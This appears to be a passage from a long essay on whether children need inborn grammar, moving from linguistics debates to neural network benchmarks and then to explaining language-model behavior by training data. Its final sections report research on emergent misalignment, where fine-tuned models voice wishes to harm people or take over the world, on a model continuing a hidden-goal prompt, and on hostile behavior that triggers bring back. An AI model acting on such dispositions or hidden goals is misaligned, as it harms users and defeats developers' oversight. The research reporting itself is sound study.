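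To their credit, Legate and Yang tried to estimate how much evidence children need by looking at something else they learn at about the same age. English-speaking toddlers often leave out the subject of a sentence, as in "Want cookie", and they stop at about three. Legate and Yang counted as evidence against this habit sentences like "There's a train coming", in which "there" refers to nothing and is present only because English requires a subject. Such sentences made up 1.2% of a sample of adult speech. The crucial questions in Nina's recordings made up 0.03% of all sentences, forty times less. Legate and Yang concluded that children can't be learning the main-auxiliary rule from examples.

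The comparison is ingenious but not neutral between theories of how children learn. As Legate and Yang themselves point out, nearly every English sentence an adult says has a subject, so a child relying on ordinary experience could learn from far more than 1.2% of sentences. The figure is that low only if children ignore most of this evidence and wait for the special sentences with "there", as some theories of inborn grammar propose. The comparison also assumes that learning to form questions is as hard as learning not to drop subjects, but either could be much easier than the other.

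Pullum and Scholz also examined three other standard examples. In two of them, what linguists claimed children know was probably not true of English. One claim was that children know without being taught that English allows "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater", because only irregular plurals can come first in a compound. But English has many compounds that begin with regular plurals, such as "drinks trolley" and "rules committee". Another claim was that sentences like "It may have been raining" are too rare for children to learn from. Pullum and Scholz found "must have been dreaming" in *Peter Pan* and estimated that one sentence in every 3,000 or 4,000 is of this kind. They also argued that a child may not need to hear any, as long as it has learned separately what can follow "may", "have" and "been".

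### A learner without a built-in preference for phrases

That last point also applies to questions. Both sides had been counting only the sentences that directly settle which rule is correct. But the main-auxiliary rule depends on words forming phrases, and every sentence a child hears may contain some evidence that they do.

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested the idea in 2011, again with speech addressed to Adam. They replaced the words with their grammatical categories and compared several types of grammar. One was a bare list of the sentence patterns that had occurred. Others built sentences from left to right, one word after another, and others nested phrases inside phrases. They scored each grammar $G$ on the data $D$ by a standard rule of probability:

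$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G) \times P(G)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data. It is low for a grammar that allows many sentences nobody says, for the same reason that the silence counted against $L_\infty$. The second term is higher for simpler grammars.

When the researchers used only the most common sentence patterns, the bare list scored best. With the full collection, the nested grammar scored best, because a list long enough to cover everything was too complicated. The nested grammar could also produce yes/no questions of the crucial kind, which nobody in the recordings had asked Adam. The scoring didn't favor nested phrases as such, so the nested grammar's advantage came from ordinary sentences and a general preference for simplicity.

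This is a serious reply to Chomsky, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. The researchers supplied the grammatical categories and included nested grammars among the options, so the learner only had to choose a nested grammar, not invent one. A child could also know that sentences consist of phrases without knowing the rule for questions. The child could group the words of "The man who did read the book will leave" correctly and still form the question by moving the first auxiliary, "did", instead of "will".

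In the same year, Robert Berwick, Chomsky and others defended the argument differently. According to King, they held that the question example had always been a simple illustration for a general audience, and that children could not learn deeper features of syntax from what they hear. They may be right, but this defense gives up the example that Chomsky's side had relied on most for decades, and the argument must then meet Pullum and Scholz's five demands separately for each deeper feature.

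### Some bias, or a bias for language

People have used the poverty of the stimulus to support the conclusion that children must have some inductive bias, and also the much stronger conclusion that they have a bias specific to language.

| Premise | Needed for "some bias" | Needed for "a bias specific to language" |
|---|---|---|
| What children hear fits more than one rule | yes | yes |
| Children reliably end up with the same rule | yes | yes |
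| Children hear too few sentences that distinguish the rules | no | yes |
| No general preference, such as one for simplicity, would lead them to the right rule from everything else they hear | no | yes |

The first two premises are nearly beyond dispute, and the counting argument with the lamp needs only those two. Legate and Yang made the same point about questions. Besides the first-auxiliary rule, a child has to exclude rules such as "move the last auxiliary" or "move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". More examples would still leave some such rules possible, so the number of crucial questions in Nina's recordings doesn't affect this argument. But children don't need inborn knowledge of grammar to ignore prime numbers, since people also ignore them when learning to cook or play football.

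Behaviorists had accepted this weaker conclusion all along. The philosopher W. V. Quine, who shared much of Skinner's outlook, wrote that the behaviorist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck" in innate equipment for learning. Quine thought that people must have an inborn sense of which things resemble each other before they can learn anything from examples or reinforcement. He considered this sense necessary for learning a language but never claimed it was sufficient. Chomsky agreed that innate structure exists, writing in 1975 that "no rational person denies this", and said the disagreement was about what kind of structure it is.

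Legate and Yang summarized the argument as saying that if people know something that their experience underdetermines, the knowledge must be innate. That summary goes straight from the first two premises to a claim about inborn knowledge of grammar. But the argument also depends on the last two premises, and neither is secure. The third is uncertain because several hundred examples may or may not be too few. The work of Perfors and her colleagues is evidence against the fourth, at least for the discovery that sentences have phrases, and Pinker's suggestion about background clauses is another way it could be false.

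It is also unclear how far inborn grammar would help. *Child language acquisition* (Ambridge, Pine and Lieven, 2014) reviewed five problems that linguists had proposed inborn grammar to solve, including this one, and argued that it didn't help with any of them. A child born with the main-auxiliary rule would still have to work out from speech which words are auxiliaries and where the subject of a sentence ends. Any learner would need the ability to do that, with or without an inborn rule.

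## 1986–2026: What neural networks learn from a child's amount of language

Experimenters choose every sentence a neural network reads, so they can withhold one kind of question from it, which nobody could do while raising a child. For forty years, both sides of the argument about grammar have used networks as stand-ins for children, training them at first on a few hundred verbs and recently on as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

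### From verbs to questions

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They gave it pairs such as "walk" and "walked" or "come" and "came", but no rule about adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions. It learned most of the pairs and produced reasonable forms for many new verbs. For a while it made mistakes on irregular verbs it had already learned, much as children who have been saying "came" start to say "comed".

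Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the childlike phase came from the training schedule, which began with 10 common verbs and then suddenly added 410 more, most of them regular. They objected that the network coded each word as an unordered set of three-sound fragments, known as Wickelphones. They also objected that the network could have learned just as easily to form the past tense by saying the verb backward, which no human language does.

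The language scientists Futrell and Mahowald point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that Pinker and Prince spent much of their paper treating Wickelphones as a flaw of neural networks in general, when using them was a choice made in one network, and one hardly anyone would make today. Pinker and Prince's complaint about backward verbs has lasted better, and Chomsky made essentially the same one about language models in 2023.

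In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained networks on Chomsky's own example, turning statements into questions. The training examples all fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-auxiliary rule, and the networks were then tested on sentences where the rules disagree. Standard networks mostly favored the first-auxiliary rule, which is wrong. The designs that reliably favored the main-auxiliary rule processed each sentence along a tree of phrases given to them, so the experimenters had supplied the structure that Chomsky thought children must be born with.

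Futrell and Mahowald describe work by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who used the same sentences but trained networks to predict every word instead of only converting statements into questions. These networks did learn the main-auxiliary rule. A likely reason comes from earlier work on children by Perfors and her colleagues, who suggested that phrases give the simplest account of all the sentences together. A network that has to predict every word has to account for all of them.

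*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports another of Ahuja's tests. The training text resembled English, but each verb came directly after its subject, so there were no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table." A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun would have fit all of this text and would produce "the cabinets are", but the networks produced "is".

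### A benchmark for the poverty of the stimulus

Experiments like these mostly used artificial sentences, and commercial language models are trained on vastly more text than any child hears. In 2026 Xiulin Yang (not the Yang who counted Nina's questions with Legate) and colleagues published a benchmark, a standard set of tests, meant to avoid both problems. They compiled collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to cover the range of estimates for what a child has heard by about age five, and one of 100 million for early adolescence. About three quarters of each of the three smaller collections was transcribed speech, including parents' talk to young children, ordinary conversation and film subtitles. The rest was simple writing such as children's stories.

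The tests cover four features of English that linguists have often said children could not learn from what they hear:

- **Questions.** These test the main-auxiliary rule, with sentences like "Will the man who did read the book leave?"
- **Islands.** English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Linguists call the parts of a sentence that a question word can't come out of islands.
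- **Binding.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- **"Wanna".** People say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", although "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine.

Each item is a pair of sentences, only one of them grammatical, and there are 500 pairs for each of nine subtypes. A model scores a point if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.4, when asked directly to pick the grammatical sentence, scored above 90% on all nine subtypes, so the pairs seem sound.

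The researchers then removed the direct evidence by deleting questions that have a relative clause attached to the subject, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", and sentences in which a word like "himself" follows at least two nouns or pronouns. Islands and "wanna" have no direct evidence of this kind to remove. The researchers designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little. For questions, it removed 0.22% of all sentences, about seven times the share of crucial questions that Legate and Yang had found in Nina's recordings. When the researchers checked 1,000 suspicious sentences of each kind that had survived, they found no crucial questions and six crucial examples of binding. They also made a second version of the data with the direct evidence put back at its natural rate, and a third from Wikipedia.

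Three kinds of model learned from these texts. Transformers are the design behind today's language models. LSTMs are an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using little more than a table of counts.

These are the Transformers' scores, in percent. The training text for the first three rows contained no direct evidence. The last row shows the original GPT-2, a 2019 model of the same design that learned from 40 gigabytes of text, very roughly seven billion words.

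| Training text | Islands | Questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| 30 million words | 72.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| 50 million words | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| 100 million words, nothing removed | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-2 | 95.1 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

With 10 million words and no direct evidence, the Transformers did better than chance on all four features. This result counts against one premise of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that a learner who relies on experience can't learn something without meeting the crucial evidence for it. Putting the evidence back made no consistent difference, and on questions it never changed the scores by more than 1.4 points. If Transformers are any guide, the type of sentence that Pullum, Scholz, Legate and Yang argued over matters very little.

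I would not lean on the question scores, though, and neither should anyone who wants to refute Chomsky with them.

The margin over guessing is small and shrinks as the training text grows, and at 100 million words it is no longer reliable. When trained on 10 million words, the 5-gram model scored 60.7% on questions, five points above the Transformer, even though it sees only the previous four words and cannot represent a clause. Local word patterns in the test sentences can evidently produce scores like these, so the scores are poor evidence that a network has found the main-auxiliary rule.

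The averages also combine very different scores. With 100 million words of training data, the Transformers scored 91.1% on binding when the wrong noun was in an outer clause, as in the example with the boy and the girl, but only 55.1% when it was inside a possessive, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself."

LSTMs trained on the same 50 million words did better than Transformers on islands (82.9% against 72.2%) but worse than chance on questions (45.8%). Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored only 25.6% on "wanna", very probably because encyclopedias hardly ever contain the word.

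### Giving the network a head start

Yang and colleagues also gave small Transformers one of three kinds of built-in structure before training them on the 10-million-word text that lacked direct evidence.

The first was practice with strings of nested brackets, which contain phrases within phrases but no English. The second used a parser to work out the grammatical structure of every training sentence, and the researchers steered the network's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier word, to follow that structure. The third imitated a young child's short memory. On pass $t$ through the text, it subtracted $0.6^t \times d$ from the attention score of a word $d$ places back. Distant words therefore counted for little at first, but after ten passes $0.6^t$ had shrunk to about 0.006 and the penalty was negligible.

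On broad tests of English grammar, the parser's guidance helped most, followed by the short memory. On the four disputed features, the gains were smaller and uneven. Guidance helped with binding and questions, and brackets combined with short memory helped with islands. This fits poorly with Chomsky's view, which would expect built-in syntax to matter most on these features. But the researchers tried only one version of each idea, and a parser's output is not the same as whatever a child might be born with.

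Built-in structure can help considerably when it suits the material. Teney and colleagues improved learning on all seven of their datasets by tuning a network's activation functions to each one. Functions tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about word order and not just word frequency. They consisted of 128 numbers and were not a grammar.

### The comparison with children

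Yang and colleagues took children's scores from earlier studies. The last column below gives the Transformers' scores after training on 50 million words with the direct evidence left in.

| Feature | Younger children | Older children | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands, "after seeing" type | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 91.7% |
| Islands, relative-clause type | 55.3% (3–4) | 92.5% (4–5) | 51.0% |
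| Questions | 38% (3–4½) | 80% (4½–6) | 54.1% |
| Binding | 57.5% (4–4½) | 89.4% (6–6½) | 62.1% |

The children had to speak or act out sentences, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The row for questions is the most misleading, because its 38%, from Crain and Nakayama's younger group, reflects every kind of mistake. None of those children made the first-auxiliary mistake. Three-year-olds were already close to perfect on the choice that the benchmark gives the networks, so the gap is wider than it looks.

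A learner with no built-in syntax can learn something about islands and binding from a child's amount of text, so the claim that this is impossible looks wrong. But children usually learn more from less data. To explain this, Yang and colleagues suggest that speech may contain more information than current networks can exploit, or that children have something more than statistical learning. Neither explanation requires that children have an ability specific to language.

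### Languages that no child could learn

In a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible." An impossible language is one whose rules no human language could have. The usual examples have rules that depend on counting words, such as a rule that "not" is always the third word. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that the rules of real grammars depend on phrases and never on counting words.

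The charge that neural networks would learn any language equally well resembles Chomsky's complaint about Skinner's account of the visitor who says "Dutch". An account that would fit any remark can't explain why the visitor made that one, and such a learner can't explain why human languages are as they are. If the charge were true, it would also support people who explain models entirely by their training data, since the network would contribute almost nothing.

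Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald et al. (2024), in *Mission*, found that the only experimental paper Chomsky and his allies had cited for the claim was a 2020 study of older networks. They trained separate small GPT-2 models on English and on each of a dozen altered versions of it, with five random seeds for each. The table lists some of the alterations, from hardest to easiest.

| Alteration | What "They clean his very messy shelf" could become |
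|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | "his shelf They messy clean very" |
| One fixed scramble for each sentence length | "messy They shelf very clean his" |
| One fixed scramble within each group of three | "his They clean shelf very messy" |
| The whole sentence backward | "shelf messy very his clean They" |
| A plural marker four words after the verb | "They clean his very messy shelf PLURAL" |

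They measured difficulty by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. Unaltered English, or its nearest equivalent, always had the lowest perplexity. The differences were large for the scrambles, smaller for reversal, and very small for the counting rule. For the counting rule, they also measured the surprisal of the marker itself, which is $-\log_2 p$ when the network gives the marker probability $p$. The networks gave the marker a higher probability when it came directly after the verb than when they had to count to it, but they did learn to count.

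Some of the difficulty comes from the languages and not from the network. Six different words can stand in 720 orders, so shuffling them at random can multiply perplexity by up to $720^{1/6} \approx 3$, even for a perfect predictor. But a fixed scramble that anyone could undo adds no randomness. If $f$ is the scramble, $X$ the sentence and $H$ the amount of uncertainty, then

$$H(f(X)) = H(X)$$

and a perfect predictor would find the scrambled sentences exactly as predictable overall as English. **When a network finds them harder, the reason must lie in the network.** The fixed scrambles are therefore the more informative part of the experiment.

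These experiments don't show that the network's preferences are like a child's, however. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, who had written the 2020 study, argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the hard languages are just more complex or more random, and that the models' success with some of the others shows that they don't learn as people do. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the counting experiment can't show a preference for rules based on phrases, because a marker directly after the verb doesn't depend on phrases any more than a marker four words later does. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the ranking of the languages is arbitrary, because nothing explains why one should count as more impossible than another.

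Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six alterations of each. The real language was easier for the network in 28 of 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. Every version of Russian and Italian was harder for the network than any version of the other seven languages.

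The results behind this total varied by alteration. Swapping neighboring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder. If each language were equally likely to become harder or easier, that would happen about 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one such result across six alterations is about 11%. Reversing whole sentences made only two of the nine harder. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenization and training settings might explain why their results differ from those of Kallini's group. They reply that a good measure of what is learnable shouldn't depend so heavily on these choices, which is fair, but it counts against both experiments.

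Wang and Ma (2026) got results closer to Kallini's in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*. Their GPT-2 models had up to 2.25 times as much prediction error on reversed English as on ordinary English. A rule that placed "not" according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words was clearly harder to learn in a small set of simple sentences, but hardly harder in a larger, more natural set. LSTMs performed about the same on all the languages. Wang and Ma trained each network only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

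Futrell and Mahowald think Kallini's results reflect a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together, as "brown" and "box" are in "big brown box". Scrambling separates such words, but reversal keeps them just as close. That may be why scrambled English is reliably hard to learn while the experiments disagree about reversed English. This preference would be the network's own and useful for learning human languages, but it is not a preference for phrases.

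People may not meet Chomsky's standard either. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Other linguists draw the opposite conclusion from the study, because the two versions engaged different parts of the brain. Futrell and Mahowald agree with the commentary *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) that the useful question is which languages are hard for a network to learn, and why.

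### Whether language models refute Chomsky

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), a chapter that had circulated since 2023, that the models are genuine theories of language. He says they learned grammar without any of the methods that some linguists had insisted on, and that they undermine strong claims that language is innate.

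Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Steven Piantadosi in 2023. They argued that children need far less data than language models do, and that we can learn about as much about children from language models as we can about how birds fly from airplanes. They also argued that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict, and that judging whether a model matches human ability already requires a theory of that ability.

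The objection about data has since weakened, because the 2026 benchmark used a child's amount of text and the networks still learned something about islands and binding. The objection holds up well for questions. Futrell and Mahowald answer the comparison with birds by citing research on vision. Networks that engineers built to recognize objects developed edge detectors like those in animal brains, apparently because a hard problem has few good solutions. That is a reason to look for similar parallels in language, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one exists.

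Futrell and Mahowald reject Piantadosi's conclusion as well as the view that language models are irrelevant. They think linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know, but that the models undermine the idea that a learner must have hard limits on the grammars it can consider. In the formula that Perfors and her colleagues used, $P(G)$ is the weight a grammar has before any evidence. A hard limit sets $P(G)$ to zero for the forbidden grammars, so no amount of evidence can make the learner accept them. A soft preference only makes $P(G)$ small. If a learner starts out favoring one grammar over another by 9 to 1, and the evidence favors the second by 100 to 1, the learner ends up favoring the second by about 11 to 1. Large neural networks can represent almost anything, including pure memorization of their training text, yet they generalize well, which suggests that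 soft preferences can explain much of what linguists had attributed to hard limits.

Their article drew 25 commentaries. It tells its story through Norm, a linguist, and Claudette, an engineer, who meet for lunch. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz complained that by the end "Norm is on the menu." They also argued that the contrast between hard and soft makes little sense, since every learner has a fixed set of hypotheses it can represent. Futrell and Mahowald agreed that every learner has such a set but thought the point trivial, because knowing which hypotheses a network can represent explains very little about which of them it learns.

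In their 2026 answer they also attacked what they call the String Statistics Strawman. Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple word statistics can't capture grammar, and some critics conclude that language models can't either, because they too learn from strings of words. But children learn from streams of sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. The benchmark supports this objection to some extent. The 5-gram model, a descendant of the models Chomsky had in mind, stayed below chance on binding at every size, while the Transformer rose from 53% to 73%.

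Futrell and Mahowald think the burden of proof is now on those who believe that inborn grammar lets children learn from so little. Building grammatical structure into networks has helped somewhat but has not closed the gap, and formal linguistics has produced no rival model that learns a language as well. The lack of a rival is a good reason to keep studying networks, but it is weak evidence about children. Futrell and Mahowald also say it would be informative to find a structure that networks cannot learn from a human amount of data. The rule for questions is probably the best candidate so far, since the Transformers' scores on it did not rise between 10 and 100 million words.

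## 2025–2026: Explaining language models by their training text and rewards

A table of word counts did badly on binding in the grammar benchmark, but counts can still explain a good deal of what a much better model does, because pretraining pushes the model's predictions toward the word frequencies in its training text. Suppose "to be or not to" occurs 1,000 times in that text and "be" comes next 980 times. A network that could produce any set of probabilities would minimize its prediction error on those passages by giving "be" a probability of 0.98.

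### Counting what comes next

Let $N(c)$ be the number of times a context $c$ occurs in the training text, and $N(c\,t)$ the number of times the token $t$ comes right after it. The probability that minimizes the pretraining error is then

$$p(t \mid c) = \frac{N(c\,t)}{N(c)}$$

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared next-token frequencies in the training data with the probabilities that trained models give. Anyone can compute the frequencies without looking at the model, so this explanation passes the test that Skinner's account of "Dutch" failed.

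Izzo used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights and come with their complete training text. Izzo measured the gap between a model and the frequencies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example above, a model that gave "be" a probability of 0.90 and moved the missing 0.08 to other words would have a distance of 0.08.

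Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of such passages. Izzo instead drew about 84,000 passages of 1 to 64 tokens, spread fairly evenly over lengths and frequencies. For about 20% of them, the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. Because the sample was balanced this way, the percentage would be different for ordinary text. The best matches were mostly templates and code that recur many thousands or millions of times and always continue the same way.

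Izzo then looked for the source of the other 80%. One possible source was the way training cuts text into blocks of 2,048 tokens. A Pythia model always predicts from the text between the start of a block and some point in it, so the frequencies it could match exactly are those of passages that start a block. But the models matched these frequencies slightly less well than the overall ones, and moving the starting point by 1 or 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. To rule out a programming error, Izzo also trained a model on just two batches of text, and the expected effect appeared.

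Another possible cause was the network's last step, which computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers (2,560 in one of the larger models). A network built this way can't represent every possible set of probabilities. Izzo fitted the frequencies directly with only this restriction and got much closer to them than any trained model had, so the restriction doesn't seem to be the main problem. However, Izzo fitted only 84,000 passages, which is far easier than fitting the roughly 300 billion predictions in a full training run.

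Chance explains some of the gap between the models and the frequencies. Researchers had trained several copies of the smaller models on the same text with different random seeds. Copies of the 70-million-weight model differed more from each other than from the frequencies. In the two larger sizes that Izzo compared, the copies were closer to each other than to the frequencies. The larger networks had learned similar answers that are hard to explain by the frequencies.

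These answers still depend partly on the data. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the training text, so counting gives a probability of 1 to whatever came next. The largest model spread its probability over many words, which is more sensible, because it had learned from all the other sentences in which people list problems. Counting exact matches ignores those sentences, and the formula does not specify which of them are similar enough to count. The network has to determine that, like the learner in Skinner's account of new sentences.

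Rare passages account for most of the worst mismatches. More surprisingly, the models were also a poor fit for some contexts that occur more than 10,000 times and have many possible continuations, such as a line of code that breaks off just before the programmer names a variable. Among frequent contexts, the correlation between the variety of continuations and the distance was 0.81 for the largest model. That model fitted varied contexts better when they were longer, which Izzo attributes to an inductive bias of the Transformer design.

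The formula is also undefined for any context that isn't in the training text, because it then divides zero by zero. Almost every long conversation with a chatbot is such a context. And the formula applies to only one token at a time, whereas people who worry about a model's dispositions want to know whether it will lie or give dangerous advice over hundreds of tokens. Explaining such behavior by the training text requires a cruder description of the text than exact counts.

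### Characters learned from the text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose such a description. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They start from the fact that much of the training text is by or about people. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pretraining therefore teaches the network many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

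This yields a rule for predicting the effects of training. Take a training example in which the model learns to answer $x$ with $y$, and ask what sort of character would say $y$ in response to $x$. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works like the rule of probability that Perfors and her colleagues used to compare grammars:

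$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong, but it makes the reasoning easy to follow. The last term, the weight a character has before fine-tuning begins, comes from earlier training. So the persona selection model is a training-data explanation in which pretraining supplies the built-in structure for all later training.

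Independent evidence suggests that the characters exist inside the network before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 pretraining snapshots of the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. Patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" appeared early and remained stable. Experimenters can make a model show one of these traits by adding the corresponding pattern to its activity.

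Training text can also explain some odd behavior. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them. In an earlier experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training text included no examples of Pangolin speaking, but when told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

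### Insecure code and hostile answers

The rule's best-known application is to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it act against what developers and users would want in unrelated situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots to answer programming requests with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. Some said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the request presented it as educational.

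The persona rule explains both results. The table uses invented numbers for three characters the Assistant might turn out to be. The second column gives their weights before fine-tuning, and the third gives the chance that each would write insecure code without being asked.

| Character | Weight at the start | Chance of insecure code | Weight after one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 1% | 47% | 2% |
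| Careless | 2% | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 24% | 57% |

Real training is much more gradual, but the logic is the same. One piece of insecure code is weak evidence of malice, but a consistent run of it is strong evidence. If the user asks for insecure code, however, all three characters would probably write it. The three numbers in the third column are then similar, and the weights hardly change. Researchers use this effect in inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, compares the difference this request makes to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

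The table also shows that the rule can't settle whether the model will become careless or malicious, because that depends on numbers nobody has measured. If the fine-tuned models had turned sloppy, someone could have said that training had selected a sloppy character. This is the same problem as with "Dutch", so the account needs evidence about the character that doesn't come from the hostile answers. Marks and colleagues describe some from OpenAI, where researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions. They could strengthen or weaken the misbehavior by adjusting this feature, which also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The Brelands had roughly the same kind of independent evidence for instinct, because untrained pigs also root.

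*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model received earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. These models became broadly misaligned, though less so than models trained on the lowest-voted answers. The paper doesn't present this result as evidence for erosion, but it favors that explanation, because nothing about a well-liked chemistry answer suggests a hostile writer. But erosion alone doesn't explain why it matters so much whether the user asks for insecure code, since the model learns the same code either way. Both explanations are probably partly right.

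A request also gives less protection than it seemed to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, after several remedies, hostile behavior still comes back when the prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding data. Models trained with inoculation prompts have the same problem.

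The triggers don't behave as we would expect if the model had learned when to play the villain, as a persona theorist could argue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that even prompts that seem to mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt can bring the behavior back. The best predictor was how similar the model's internal activity on a prompt was to its activity on the inoculation prompt, which worked better than comparing the texts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark bad behavior. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with an English synonym often still produced misaligned answers, and how often varied widely between random seeds. A careful reader would distinguish "you are in quarantine" from "you are not in quarantine", so something simpler than inference about character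 must be at work in these cases.

### How much the data predict

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the outcome came from the model and how much from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-weight Qwen models on several narrow datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and scored the answers to up to 1,414 questions for harmlessness. They then correlated these scores with the purely pretrained version's scores on the same questions. The correlations averaged about 0.3 at best, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for at most about 9% (the square of 0.3) of the variation between questions.

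They did better with the network's internal activity. From its activity on a question *before* the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness afterward. The model's past therefore contributes a lot, but it doesn't determine the result alone, since fine-tuning on medical advice and on code did not produce nearly the same score for each question. Their method also needs the scores of some questions before it can predict the rest, so it can't make the kind of forecast Skinner hoped for, because someone has to do the fine-tuning first.

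The choice of fine-tuning data has effects that the idea of a character does not obviously predict. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) to make twelve sets of bad answers, then fine-tuned a model on each set and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily from one topic to another, but much less easily from one task to another. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in sports, and often gave bad advice, but it was less affected when it wrote summaries. A malicious character should presumably be malicious in every task. The tasks may differ partly because some give less opportunity for harm. It is hard, for example, to write a summary of a mathematical passage that is harmful but still makes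 sense.

Several papers try to predict the spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that it depends on which character the training prompts bring out, relative to the model's default one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models and compared how often the trained persona appeared inside the training topic, $p$, and outside it, $q$. The two often followed a straight line after a transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ that stretches percentages near 0 and 100:

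$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This result is unusually regular for the field. But the slope $b$ depended on which layers the researchers let training change. When training changed only early layers, the line was steeper, so unsafe behavior outside the topic grew more for each increase within it. The line therefore depends on both the data and the learner. Experiments that train different learners on the same data address this more directly.

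Askin and colleagues also found a case in which the text matters less than the objective. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher normally generates the text too, but the researchers took the text and the probabilities from different sources. The table shows how often the student gave misaligned answers, averaged over four tests.

| Teacher misaligned on | Text by a model misaligned on | Student's misaligned answers |
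|---|---|---|
| medical tutoring | medical tutoring | 52.8% |
| medical tutoring | sports summaries | 51.7% |
| sports summaries | medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| sports summaries | sports summaries | 16.4% |

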